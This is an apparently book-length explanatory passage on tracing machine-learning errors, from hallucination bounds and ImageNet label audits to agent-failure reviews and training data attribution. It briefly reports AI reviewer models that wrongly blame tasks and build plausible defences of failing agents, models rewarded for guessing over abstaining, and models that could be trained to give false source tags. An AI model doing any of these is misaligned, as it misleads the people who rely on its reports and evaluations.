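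The general result compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random false ones. The model classifies a statement as true if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − T/E − δ

where T is the number of possible true statements and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out at that threshold. For birthdays, T/E is about 1/364, and Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after the first stage of training. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it misclassifies nearly half of the statements, and its error rate must be close to 100%. For spelling, which has clear patterns, the misclassification rate is low and the formula forces few errors.

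The bound applies most directly to base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. It extends an earlier result by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the earlier bound gives no information once the training text is large enough compared with the number of statements missing from it, although another form avoids this with an extra assumption.

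These errors fit partly on both sides of the split. They are learning errors, because one more sentence in the training text could have prevented any of them. But no learning method could have avoided them with the text it had, except by declining to answer. They resemble Young's example, in which a single observation from the right place is enough to answer the question.

A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, as Kalai and colleagues note, but it would be useless. A useful model has to abstain on the facts it lacks and answer the rest. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose two models can each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing. One abstains on the other 300 and scores 700. The other guesses, gets 30 of them right and scores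 730, with 270 wrong answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the model that guesses would score 460 and the other would still score 700. A developer could remove all 270 errors by training the model to abstain instead of guessing, without finding out why it lacks any particular fact.

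## What case-by-case reviews of errors have found

The lowest possible error rate is an average over a whole task, so it doesn't explain any particular wrong answer. Several research teams have instead reviewed errors one at a time. They often found a plausible cause, but in many cases the model was right and the answer key was wrong.

### The ImageNet review of 2022

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers use to test image classifiers. Its validation set has 50,000 images, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. According to *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), the predictions of the best models of the time didn't match about 11% of these labels. Human raters examined some of the mismatches and found clear mistakes, correct answers that were counted as wrong because of the label, and cases they couldn't decide.

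In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that one large classifier, ViT-3B, made on part of the validation set. These were answers missing from earlier researchers' lists of acceptable labels, which allowed more than one label for an image that shows several things, such as an ox and a barn in a farmyard. A panel of five people overturned or set aside 298 of the apparent mistakes (44%) because the answer was right, the case was unclear or the official label was faulty. That left 378 mistakes and raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%.

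The panel sorted the 378 mistakes into four categories. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each.

| Category | What the model did | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | Confused two similar classes | A French horn called a cornet | 64.0% |
| Fine-grained, out of vocabulary | Named the class closest to something that has no class of its own | A butterflyfish called a rock beauty | 14.3% |
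| Spurious correlation | Named something absent that often appears in such scenes | "Ski" for a ski mask in the Alps | 13.8% |
| Non-prototypical | Failed on an unusual member of a class | An odd-looking whistle called perfume | 7.9% |

The panel also judged 40.7% of the mistakes to be major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would not make them.

These categories mostly describe the mistakes without explaining them. The panel found that most of the class pairs the model confused occurred only once or twice. It concluded that cleaning or adding data for a few classes would leave a large fraction of the mistakes in place. The largest group of errors in the review therefore had no single repair.

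Peychev and colleagues wrote a program that assigns the same four categories and ran it on the errors of 962 models. Of the panel's 378 mistakes, the program left 62 unexplained and matched the panel's category on 231 of the other 316, or 73%. Labeling every mistake "fine-grained" would have matched 69%, because the panel put 217 of the 316 in that category. The published counts give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.44. Peychev and colleagues reviewed the 85 disagreements and thought the panel's category was clearly better in only 32, so two careful reviews of the same mistake can reasonably reach different categories.

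The panel picked 68 major mistakes that at least three of four very different models had made and that people found unambiguous. Most older networks got between 10 and 25 of these images right. CoCa, one of the strongest models of 2022, got 42 right.

### Faults in the answer key

The panel looked only at images that a model got wrong, so it never saw a faulty label that the model had reproduced. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues avoided this gap in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) by having seven trained annotators relabel the whole validation set. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images show objects from more than one class.

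One photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake. Non-experts can hardly tell the two species apart. The annotators confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which no classifier could have done from the pixels.

The new labels have errors too. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) rechecked images where OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with their own careful relabelling. In about half of these cases, the annotators replaced their label with the model's answer or added the answer to it.

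For AI agents, the answer key is usually a program that checks the finished work. *Veritas* (2026) audited such checkers by running solutions chosen to test them. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult tasks, 27 of the 82 checkers examined accepted a wrong solution or rejected a right one. One task required the price of a financial option and the boundary at which to exercise it, but the checker did not test the boundary. In the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the checkers for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution with one piece missing.

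Most of the defects in *Veritas* made the checker too lenient. A team that reviews only runs marked as failures will miss these defects, just as the ImageNet panel couldn't find wrong labels that matched the model's predictions. Reviewing failures does reveal checkers that are too strict. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed recorded failures of agents that operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. It separated 122 genuine failures from completed tasks that the checker had rejected and from tasks that nobody could have completed. In 39% of the genuine failures, the agent didn't check its work or didn't respond to what was on the screen. For example, one agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results".

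When a language model sorts documents into categories, errors may also come from the written rules. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) examined cases where a model's label differed from the human one. A reviewer assigns each case one of four explanations: the model broke a clear rule, the human label is wrong, the rule is unclear or contradictory, or the case can't be settled without a new rule. One rulebook they audited covers how politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached an agreement score of 0.78 (1 is perfect). Independent coders who had only the published rulebook reached about 0.43. A language model also has only the rulebook, so some of its errors may come from conventions that the original team never wrote down.

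### The family interviews

Lundberg and colleagues looked outside the data for the causes of errors in the contest to predict children's school grades. The best entry had removed only 19% of the squared error (an R² of 0.19), even with 12,942 recorded features for each child. The researchers held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 of the families. They favoured children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction, and added some whose grades it had predicted well.

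Charles, the boy with a predicted average of 3.15 and an actual one of 1.75, usually did his online schooling in the family dining room, where his parents could supervise him. For one term he took his lessons in the basement, where he also played video games. His mother then told him "no more downstairs", and he remembers getting As in all the later years. Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died after the period that the model's features covered. By 15 she was getting into fights and struggling in class, and she eventually dropped out of school.

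The interviews suggested a cause for each error, but both events happened after the period covered by the model's data. It may be true both that Charles's low grades had a cause and that the error was irreducible.

Other causes already existed by age nine, but nobody had recorded them. For example, the social network of a girl called Lola seemed to matter a great deal to how she did. Survey designers could ask about such things, but Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions. The causes they found differed from child to child, so a question that helped predict Lola's outcome might be useless for nearly everyone else.

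### Hindsight

The basement story is convincing partly because everyone who tells it knows how the term ended. Lundberg and colleagues limited the effect of hindsight by not telling the main interviewer the predicted or actual grades. But Charles and his mother knew his grades, and people who remember a bad term tend to look for something that went wrong in it. If his grades had been good, they might never have mentioned the basement.

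His grades rose after he went back upstairs, but this is weaker evidence than a true counterfactual test would give. The researchers favoured children whose grades were unusually far from the prediction, and most pupils do better after an exceptionally bad term, wherever they work. A stronger test would compare many children who studied without supervision with similar children who had it.

AI reviewers have the same problem. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, built a system that reads the records of a group of servers and works out which component failed, why and when. After a wrong diagnosis, a second AI receives the correct answer and tries to build a chain of evidence that leads to it. If it succeeds, the error is classed as a "reasoning gap", and otherwise as "data ambiguity". Gopal and Krishnan warn that a model given the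 answer can build a chain that the evidence alone would not have singled out. The method therefore undercounts ambiguous cases, because it classes some errors the system could not have avoided as reasoning gaps.

Reviewers can check for hindsight by testing whether their explanations help with cases they have not seen. Gopal and Krishnan turned their reviews of one group of servers into written rules and gave them to the system to use in diagnosing another group. With these rules, the system solved 36% of the cases, up from 14%. It solved 19% with rules that a model wrote without the reviews, using only the fault types and the list of measurements. The reviews evidently contained real information about how these servers fail, though this doesn't prove that each explanation was right about its own case.

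*ProbeAgent* (2026) uses a similar check to review AI agents' failures. It starts from a failure and a suspected cause, then creates new tasks that keep the suspected condition but change the setting. If the agent makes the same mistake again, the condition is a better candidate for the cause than one that fits only a single run. The project collected 1,244 explained failures from 22 agent set-ups.

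### AI reviewers of failed agent runs

An agent may take dozens of steps before it fails, and reading the record of those steps is slow, so researchers increasingly use other AI systems to review it. *AutoTriage*, the reviewer in *Verifying the Verifiers*, distinguishes coding agents' errors from failures caused by defective tasks. It can run the code, repeat the tests and read the error logs. The best of its nine versions, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex, agreed with human annotators with a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 among the annotators themselves.

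When weaker models erred, they blamed the task and constructed plausible defences of the agent. In a benchmark audit, a reviewer with this bias would report many defects that don't exist. *Veritas* guards against this by having a second AI try to refute each suspected defect. Its published counts also include only defects that showed up when somebody ran an actual solution through the checker.

AI reviewers can choose well among known kinds of fault. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examined failures caused by skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for a type of task. Its AI reviewer read each case three times and took the majority verdict. It matched the human auditors' broad category in 117 of 125 cases and their exact category in 111. But all 125 failures were already known to come from a skill, which is the hardest thing to establish about a new failure. Agreement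 also shows only that the AI and the auditors interpret runs similarly, and it would still be high if both were convinced by the same wrong explanation.

### Finding the decisive step

A developer usually wants to know where in the run things went wrong. AgentRx, a Microsoft tool, looks for the "critical failure step", which Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* defines as the first unrecoverable error. The tool works in four stages:

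1. It converts the records of different agents into a common format.
2. It writes rules that the run should obey, based on the descriptions of the agent's tools and the policies for the task. For example, the agent must not delete data without the user's confirmation.
3. It checks each step against the rules that apply there and logs every violation with the evidence for it.
4. A language model reads the log, picks the critical step and assigns one of nine categories, such as misreading a tool's output or inventing information.

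Microsoft tested AgentRx on 115 failed runs in which people had marked the critical step. The runs covered customer service, system troubleshooting and open-ended work on websites and files. Microsoft reports that AgentRx located the step 23.6 percentage points more often than asking a language model did, and that its attribution of root causes improved by 22.9%. In a later version of the work, *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) covers 170 runs and reports an average improvement of 75% over earlier methods. Those methods must have missed many of the steps, because if a method already found more than 57% of them, no other method could find 75% more.

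The definition also allows disagreement about which step is decisive. Suppose an agent handling a refund reads the wrong customer number at step 10, skips a check at step 25 that would have revealed the mistake, and pays the wrong person at step 40. Correcting the first error, at step 10, would have prevented the failure. But the agent could still have recovered until step 40, so the payment is the first unrecoverable error. A developer who fixed only the payment step might add a final confirmation, while one who fixed step 10 would change how the agent reads records.

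"Unrecoverable" is also a matter of degree, because an agent may act differently each time. Suppose a developer restarts this run 20 times from just after each of the three steps. The agent still succeeds 12 times after step 10, three times after step 25 and never after step 40. Only step 40 is strictly unrecoverable, yet the agent had already lost most of its chance of success by step 25. Restarts like these would measure recoverability, which annotators otherwise have to judge by reading, but the developer must be able to return the environment to an earlier state.

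Failures are harder to diagnose when several agents work together. *VerifyMAS* (2026) tries to identify both the agent responsible and the type of error. On the Aegis-Bench benchmark, its F1 score, which penalises both missed faults and false accusations, was 48 out of 100 for the agent and 25 for the type of error, but only 6 for getting both right. It did much better when choosing among only three broad kinds of failure, so much of the difficulty lies in telling similar errors apart.

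### Errors that every model makes

Suppose ten pedestrian detectors from different companies all miss the woman at dusk. If each detector missed 5% of people independently, all ten would miss the same person about once in 10 trillion cases, so the errors must have something in common. It could be the ambiguity of the image, but it could also be a flaw in the detectors' training data, so an engineer who blames the image might stop looking for a cause too early.

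The 68 hardest ImageNet images are direct evidence against the engineer's inference. At least three of four very different models got each image wrong, but the panel found the images clear, and a later model got most of them right. However, the panel chose these images partly because they were clear, so they don't show how often shared errors have a cause other than ambiguity.

Kisel and colleagues relabelled 31,250 images and found 2,972 that show some ImageNet class but not the one on the official label. Their published accuracies imply that EVA-02, the most accurate classifier they tested, gave the old, wrong label for about 61% of these images, compared with about 38% for GPT-4o. Some of these errors are understandable, because sidewinders look like horned vipers. But EVA-02 was much more accurate than GPT-4o overall, so the difference probably comes from its training on ImageNet's own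 labels, which would have taught it the same faults as the test labels.

Kisel and colleagues also tested two versions of the image network DINOv3. One compares an image with the names of the classes, and the other copies the labels of the most similar ImageNet training images. On images with a single class, the results were:

| How DINOv3 chooses a label | Accuracy where the old label was right | Accuracy where the old label was wrong |
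|---|---|---|
| Compares the image with class names | 90% | 36% |
| Copies labels from similar training images | 92% | 27% |

The version that relied on ImageNet's labels did slightly better on images whose old labels were right and clearly worse on images whose old labels were wrong. It was also the larger network, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but a larger network would not normally do worse.

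The 2022 panel also found 797 validation images that appear in the training set with a different label. Any model that memorised its training labels would disagree with the official answer on all 797, but removing these images made little difference to ViT-3B's accuracy.

Earlier work that Peychev and colleagues cite found that independently trained models share more errors than would be expected from their accuracy alone, and that training them on different data or for different objectives can make their errors more varied. This also suggests that ambiguous images are not the whole explanation, since changing the training data would then make no difference.

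An engineer can often tell the explanations apart by asking new people to label the image and by testing models trained on other data.

| Why all the models are wrong | New human reviewers | Models trained on other data |
|---|---|---|
| The image is ambiguous | Disagree with one another | Make the same error or disagree |
| The official label is wrong | Agree with the models | Agree with the models |
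| The training data share a flaw | Agree with the official label | Often get it right |

The test can fail. Non-expert reviewers might all have called the sidewinder a horned viper, and a second training set may contain the same flaw if it came from the same websites.

Volkov and colleagues used agreement between models more carefully, to estimate how many labels are wrong in newer test sets that share ImageNet's classes. They chose two models whose errors have little in common, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, and looked only at images where both gave the same answer. On ImageNet, the shared answers were wrong 4.7% of the time, judged by the corrected labels. On ImageNetV2, one of the newer sets, the shared answers contradicted the official label 11.2% of the time. They attributed the difference to faulty labels and estimated that at least 436 of 6,801 images were mislabeled. This assumes that the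 two models are no more likely to make the same mistake on the newer images than on the old ones. If the newer images are harder, some of the 436 labels are right and both models are wrong.

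## Whether an error can be traced to training data

Faulty labels in ImageNet's training set probably caused some of EVA-02's mistakes, but knowing that doesn't identify the training images behind any one mistake. Training data attribution is an attempt to find those images by estimating how much each training example contributed to a given output. If the detector missed the woman at dusk because people had overlooked similar figures when they labelled the training images, a good method would rank those images among the largest contributors.

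### Retraining without one example

The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining. An engineer removes one example, trains the model again and checks whether the error is still there. One example among thousands seldom reverses an answer, so researchers usually measure the change in loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer:

effect of an example = loss without it − loss with it

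Suppose the loss on the image of the woman is 2.30 for the original detector and 2.25 for one trained without a certain image. The effect is −0.05, so training on that image did a little harm. A positive effect would mean it helped.

An engineer with 100,000 training images would have to retrain the model 100,000 times, leaving out one image each time, to measure how each image affected an error. If each run took a day, this would take one machine 274 years. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate each image's effect without retraining.

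### Influence functions

Influence functions come from an older branch of statistics. The idea is to reduce one example's share in the training slightly, calculate how far the finished model would shift, and scale this up to complete removal. In the version that Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, set out, the estimate is

effect ≈ (1/n) × g_test · H⁻¹ g_train

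- n is the number of training examples.
- g_train is the gradient of the training example's loss. It is a list with one number for each of the model's weights, and each number measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases.
- g_test is the same kind of list for the case the model got wrong.
- H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves around the finished model. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the missing pull of the removed example into a shift of the weights. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small pull shifts them a long way.
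- The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

In a simple example, a model has a single weight, outputs that weight for every input, and is trained with a loss of half the squared error. Training on 100 numbers with a mean of 3 sets the weight to 3. If the right answer for a test case is 5, the test loss is 2. For a training number of 6, g_train is 3 − 6 = −3. For the test case, g_test is 3 − 5 = −2, and H is 1. Removing the 6 is therefore estimated to raise the test loss by (−2 × −3)/100, or 0.060. Retraining without it moves the weight to 2.97 and raises the test loss by 0.061.

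The estimate is good because this loss has one lowest point and training reaches it, but a neural network's loss has many low points and flat directions. For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so programs have to approximate it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the formula can still hold approximately for a network that has trained long enough with shrinking steps, which may explain why it sometimes works outside the conditions statisticians designed it for.

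### Following the training run

Another approach uses the training steps themselves, each of which moves the weights a little against the gradient of the loss on some examples. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a method called TracIn that asks how each such step changed the loss on the test case. For a step on one example,

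change in test loss ≈ −(step size) × g_test · g_train

Suppose a network has two weights. The gradient of the loss is g_train = (1, 3) on a training example and g_test = (2, −1) on the test example. Their dot product is 2 − 3 = −1, so a step of size 0.1 on the training example raises the test loss by about 0.1. The training example's total score is the sum of these effects over all the steps that used it.

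This calculation assumes that the network trains on one example at a time, which is far too slow in practice, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out. It also needs the weights from every step. TracIn instead adds up the products at a few saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this may make the scores less accurate. TracIn also measures only the immediate effect of each step, so it doesn't account for the fact that if an example had been left out, the network might have learned the same thing from later ones.

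Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, take the later steps into account. Their method gives every training example an importance of 1, where 0 would mean removal, and calculates exactly how the finished model's loss responds to a tiny change in each importance. It works backwards:

1. Starting from the finished model, the program calculates how the test loss depends on each final weight.
2. It goes back one training step, reloads the weights and examples from that step, and calculates how much each example affected the test loss through it.
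3. It calculates how the test loss depends on the weights before that step, and repeats the process until it reaches the start of training.
4. It adds up each example's contributions.

To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. For a classifier of small photographs, the rank correlation was 0.96, while existing methods reached 0.25. For the language model Gemma-2B, it was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing.

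Tracing one error this way takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model once. That is far less than retraining it 100,000 times, but the engineer has to repeat the process for every error. The training procedure must also be smooth, which means that doubling a small change in an example's importance roughly doubles the effect. Many standard procedures are not smooth and need adapting. One workaround treats the first few hundred training steps as fixed, so the method can't trace an error to anything the network learned during those steps.

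The estimates also become less accurate when more data is removed, for example 20% instead of 1%. Random removals may be an easy test for the same reason. An engineer investigating an error would remove the examples with the worst scores. Their effects are all in the same direction, so removing them could take the model further from the range where the estimates are accurate.

### Errors that need several examples

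Scoring training examples by removing them one at a time can miss a cause that several of them share. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori et al., 2016) describes a programmer whose classifier mistakes a small car for an animal because a faulty script labelled all five cars in her training data as animals. Correcting one label makes no difference, because the other four are enough to cause the error. Testing every combination of examples is infeasible even with a training set of only 1,000.

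Their tool, PSI, scores each label by its probability of sufficiency, a measure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. This is the probability that the label would bring the error about in a situation where the error is absent. PSI estimates it as follows:

1. It changes a few training labels at random and works out what classifier would result.
2. It keeps the cases where the label it is testing has changed and the error has disappeared.
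3. In each of these, it restores that label and works out the classifier again.
4. The score is the share of cases in which the error returns.

An election that A wins by 56 votes to 45 has the same structure. No single vote decided the result, but any vote for A would have been decisive if the other 100 votes had been evenly split.

Suppose the classifier gets the small car wrong whenever at least three of the five training cars have the wrong label, and PSI leaves each label unchanged with probability 0.9. Each of the five wrong labels then scores about 0.93. The label on a picture unrelated to cars scores 0.

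PSI approximates the retraining, and it works only with two simple types of classifier, logistic regression and boosted decision trees. Chakarov and colleagues tested it by putting errors into 10% of the labels. When the errors were systematic, such as marking every film review that contained a certain word as negative, between 58% and 100% of the labels PSI picked out were planted errors. When the errors were random, the figure ranged from 11%, hardly better than chance, to 93%.

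Other researchers search for the smallest set of examples whose removal would reverse a prediction. The program in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) estimates how far removing each example would move the model's score, then adds examples until their combined estimated effect is enough to cross the threshold. If the woman scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.50, four images with effects of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02 would be enough. The engineer should then retrain without those four to check the result, because the estimates may be wrong and the effects may not simply add up. Sometimes the program runs out of examples without finding a set.

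A set of training examples that would reverse a prediction if changed is not necessarily its cause in any useful sense. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) studied simple two-class models and found that they could always reverse a prediction by changing the labels of fewer than 2% of the training examples. Correct predictions can be reversed this way too, so the existence of such a set doesn't show that any example in it is faulty. The size of the set is more informative, because Yang and colleagues found that it was closely related to the share of wrong labels in the training data.

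### Training randomness

Even leave-one-out retraining can give an unclear answer, because the retrained model differs from the original partly by chance and not only because one example was removed. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how much this matters. They trained small image classifiers on very small datasets, ten times with all the images and ten times without each image in turn, and took five checkpoints from each run. They then tested, for every pair of a training image and a test image, whether removing the training image changed the loss on the test image by more than chance would.

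They report p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the removal had no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The averages were:

| Training set | New starting weights in each run | Same starting weights, new image order |
|---|---|---|
| 150 handwritten digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 small photographs | 0.692 | 0.487 |

In most of these conditions, chance obscured the effect of a typical training image, and the starting weights mattered more than the order of the images. The problem was worse in larger networks. Some pairs did show a clear, repeatable effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs.

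The study also tested influence functions and several methods based on comparing gradients. On the digits, none of the methods' average scores correlated with the true average effects. One method gave very stable scores, with an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the true effects. An engineer who judged methods by their consistency would have picked that one, but it was consistent because it left out real variation. The study used tiny datasets and predates MAGIC, so its numbers don't show how well current methods work, but retraining is still noisy.

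Mlodozeniec and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same problem, that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy." Suppose removing one image lowers the woman's score by 0.001 on average, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. An engineer would have to train about 20,000 models with the image and 20,000 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. The effect is real, but almost nobody could train enough models to confirm it. Removing a larger group of images has a larger effect, which is much easier to detect.

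Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose predicting the whole range of models that retraining could produce, because the range can change while the average stays the same. Suppose every detector trained with a certain image gives the woman a score between 0.43 and 0.47, so all of them miss her at a threshold of 0.50. Without the image, the scores are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.65. The average is still 0.45, but more than a third of the detectors now find her. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they identified training images whose removal changed the spread of the results but hardly moved the average, and confirmed this by retraining.

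Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, add that no single number can rank training examples in every case. Removing one example might raise a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every training run, while removing another might raise it by 1 point in one run out of ten and not at all in the others. The average gain is the same, but the first removal is better for a team that retrains once, and the second is better for a team that trains many models and keeps the best.

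Panda and colleagues measure an example's influence by how easily a statistical test could distinguish training with the example from training without it. They estimate this within a single training run by comparing the gradients of batches that include the example with those of batches that don't. They added 50 slanted answers about a politician to the data for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Their method ranked more than 60% of these answers in the top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. Over three training runs, its scores also varied 64% less relative to their size. On the simpler task of finding mislabelled digits, it performed about as well as TracIn.

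*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) explains that some of the variation between runs comes from the attribution method rather than from retraining. A method may compute its scores from one trained model, and another model would have given different scores. Researchers commonly average the scores from several models to reduce this noise. The average describes the training procedure in general, which may not be what an accident investigator wants to know.

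### The average model or the model that erred

Ilyas and Engstrom build MAGIC around this difference. When training is random, the expected squared error of any attribution method's prediction splits much as it did for the school grades, into

(prediction − average result)² + variance between runs

Only the first term depends on the method, so Ilyas and Engstrom call the second irreducible. Most methods therefore try to predict what would happen, on average, if somebody trained a new model without the example.

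MAGIC instead fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so that the same data always produce the same model. There is then a definite answer to what this particular model would have done without the example. Deleting the example could change the order of the remaining data even with the same random seed, so MAGIC leaves it in its place in the sequence and gives it an importance of 0.

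The price is a narrower conclusion, as an invented case shows.

| Training data | Detector with the original seed | Detectors with 100 other seeds |
|---|---|---|
| All images | Misses her | 60 miss her |
| Without the image with the worst score | Finds her | 59 miss her |
| Without the 300 images with the worst scores | Finds her | 15 miss her |

The single image passes the counterfactual test for the detector that was on the road, so it is a correct answer to why that detector missed the woman. But it is hardly a root cause, because the next detector would be about as likely to miss her whether or not the company removed the image. The 300 images are a much better candidate. An engineer can get both answers by running MAGIC for several seeds and averaging the results, which takes several times as much compute.

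An outside investigator could rarely trace an error to training data, because she would need the data, the order in which they were used in training, the random seed and a way to repeat the calculations exactly. Usually only the developer has these.

### Redundant documents in language models

A language model's training data may state the same fact in many places. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a benchmark called CATT to test how this affects attribution. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on new documents stating invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value. Only these documents could have taught the model the answers, so the researchers knew which documents an attribution method should find. They measured each method's recall. For a fact stated in 50 documents, for example, this is the share of those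 documents that the method ranks in its top 50.

TRAK, a method that approximates influence functions for large models, had a recall of about 0.9 with one document per fact, but below 0.1 with 50 documents per fact. EK-FAC, a method of the same type, had its recall fall from 0.70 to 0.45. Yu and colleagues then added distracting documents, which had the same format as the test questions but described an irrelevant function, and TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero. BM25, an old keyword-search formula, did well throughout because the functions had distinctive names.

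Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how the methods score a document. The methods average over all of a document's tokens, though only a few of them state the fact. The usual loss makes this worse, because its gradient for a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model has learned the fact so well that p is 0.99, this factor shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of its size, and the tokens that state the fact add almost nothing to the score. They switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with distractors, the recall of a simple gradient method rose from 0.01 to 1.00.

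Changing the loss also helped on another benchmark. Yu and colleagues removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest with the new loss, then retrained the model. Its factual accuracy fell by 40%, compared with 8% when they used TRAK's original scores.

Finding the documents that state a fact differs from leave-one-out attribution. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them would probably make no difference, so a perfect leave-one-out method would score all 50 near zero, while CATT counts all 50 as correct. CATT also tests where a model's knowledge came from, using one-token answers, and a method that does well at this might do worse at tracing a mistake.

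### Models that name their sources

*DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the calculation by training a language model to name the dataset behind each answer. Every dataset gets its own tag, and the model trains on each question and answer both in ordinary form and with a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Developers can later put the marker before any question to make the model add a tag.

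Mo and colleagues trained two models on five datasets, which covered subjects such as medical advice and fictitious authors. On new questions, the models gave the right tag about 96% of the time on average. They still did well when the researchers turned two datasets into multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, although methods that look for similar text failed on these questions. Developers can't add the tags to a model after it has been trained, and Mo and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags.

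A more basic reason for caution is that the task can be done without knowing what caused the answer. A separate small model, trained only to recognise which dataset a text resembled, got about 98% right. Mo and colleagues also counted a tag as right if it matched the dataset that the question came from. If a model answered a medical question wrongly because of something it learned from the data on fictitious authors, the medical tag would count as correct, although the cause was in the other dataset.

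*From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a method can be better at finding the kind of training data behind a behaviour but worse at finding the examples that affect it most. The researchers trained a small model for tabular data on 5,000 artificial tasks, each with a record of how a program had generated it. Some tasks contained a shortcut, a feature that revealed the answer. When the researchers looked for the tasks that had shaped the model's behaviour on shortcuts, TracIn's top 5% contained 1.81 times as many shortcut tasks as expected by chance, compared with 1.60 times for influence functions. But removing the shortcut tasks ranked highest by influence functions made more difference, relative to removing random ones, than removing those ranked highest by TracIn.

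In the same study, removing the 5% of all tasks with the highest influence scores lowered the model's performance on real data by 0.013, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002. The influence scores therefore contained causal information, but only about the model's average performance. Bouadi and colleagues also stress that such effects hold only for their training procedure, and that the effect of removing a group of tasks may differ from the sum of the effects of removing each task alone.

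### When retraining confirms an attribution

Suppose the engineer with the 300 suspect images trains all the detectors in the last row of the table, and also checks that removing 300 random images leaves about 60 detectors in 100 missing the woman. She then has good evidence that the suspect images contributed to the miss, under this training procedure and with the rest of the data unchanged. This is about as strong as evidence from training data gets for a single error.

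The bad scores don't show whether anything is wrong with the images. They may be badly labelled pictures of people, or they may equally be correctly labelled pictures of dark bins and doorways, which taught the detector that dark shapes at dusk are background. Either kind would score badly because it pushes the detector towards missing a pedestrian in a dark coat. In the second case, the fault is that the training set has too few people in dark coats to balance the bins and doorways.

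Attribution can't directly reveal the shortage of dusk images, because it ranks only images that were collected. If the engineer has new dusk images, she can estimate the effect of adding them, but she has to suspect the shortage first. The ranking also can't show whether the detector responded to the coat, the van or the light. To find out, she has to test the detector on altered versions of the woman's picture or examine the network's internal computations.

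## Whether an error can be traced to the input or the network's internals

The engineer can start by editing the picture. When she lightens the woman's coat and runs the same detector again, the woman's score rises from 0.30 to 0.58, above the threshold of 0.50. When she restores the coat and lightens the van behind it instead, the score rises to 0.55. Lightening an equal area of road raises it only to 0.31. The detector apparently missed the woman because her coat and the van were almost the same shade.

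This is a counterfactual test on the input. It takes seconds and needs no retraining, but changing only one thing is hard. A repainted coat may have a sharper outline as well as a lighter shade, so the engineer should also sharpen the outline of the dark coat and see whether that alone changes the result. The test is also uninformative when the original score is close to the threshold. If the woman had scored 0.49, almost any small edit might have pushed her score over it.

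### Attribution scores

Attribution methods estimate how much each pixel or word contributed to an output, since an image with a million pixels has too many possible edits to try them all. One common method multiplies each input value by its gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as that value increases. If the output is 4a − 3b, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the gradients are 4 and −3, so the contributions are 2.0 and −1.8, which add up to the output of 0.2.

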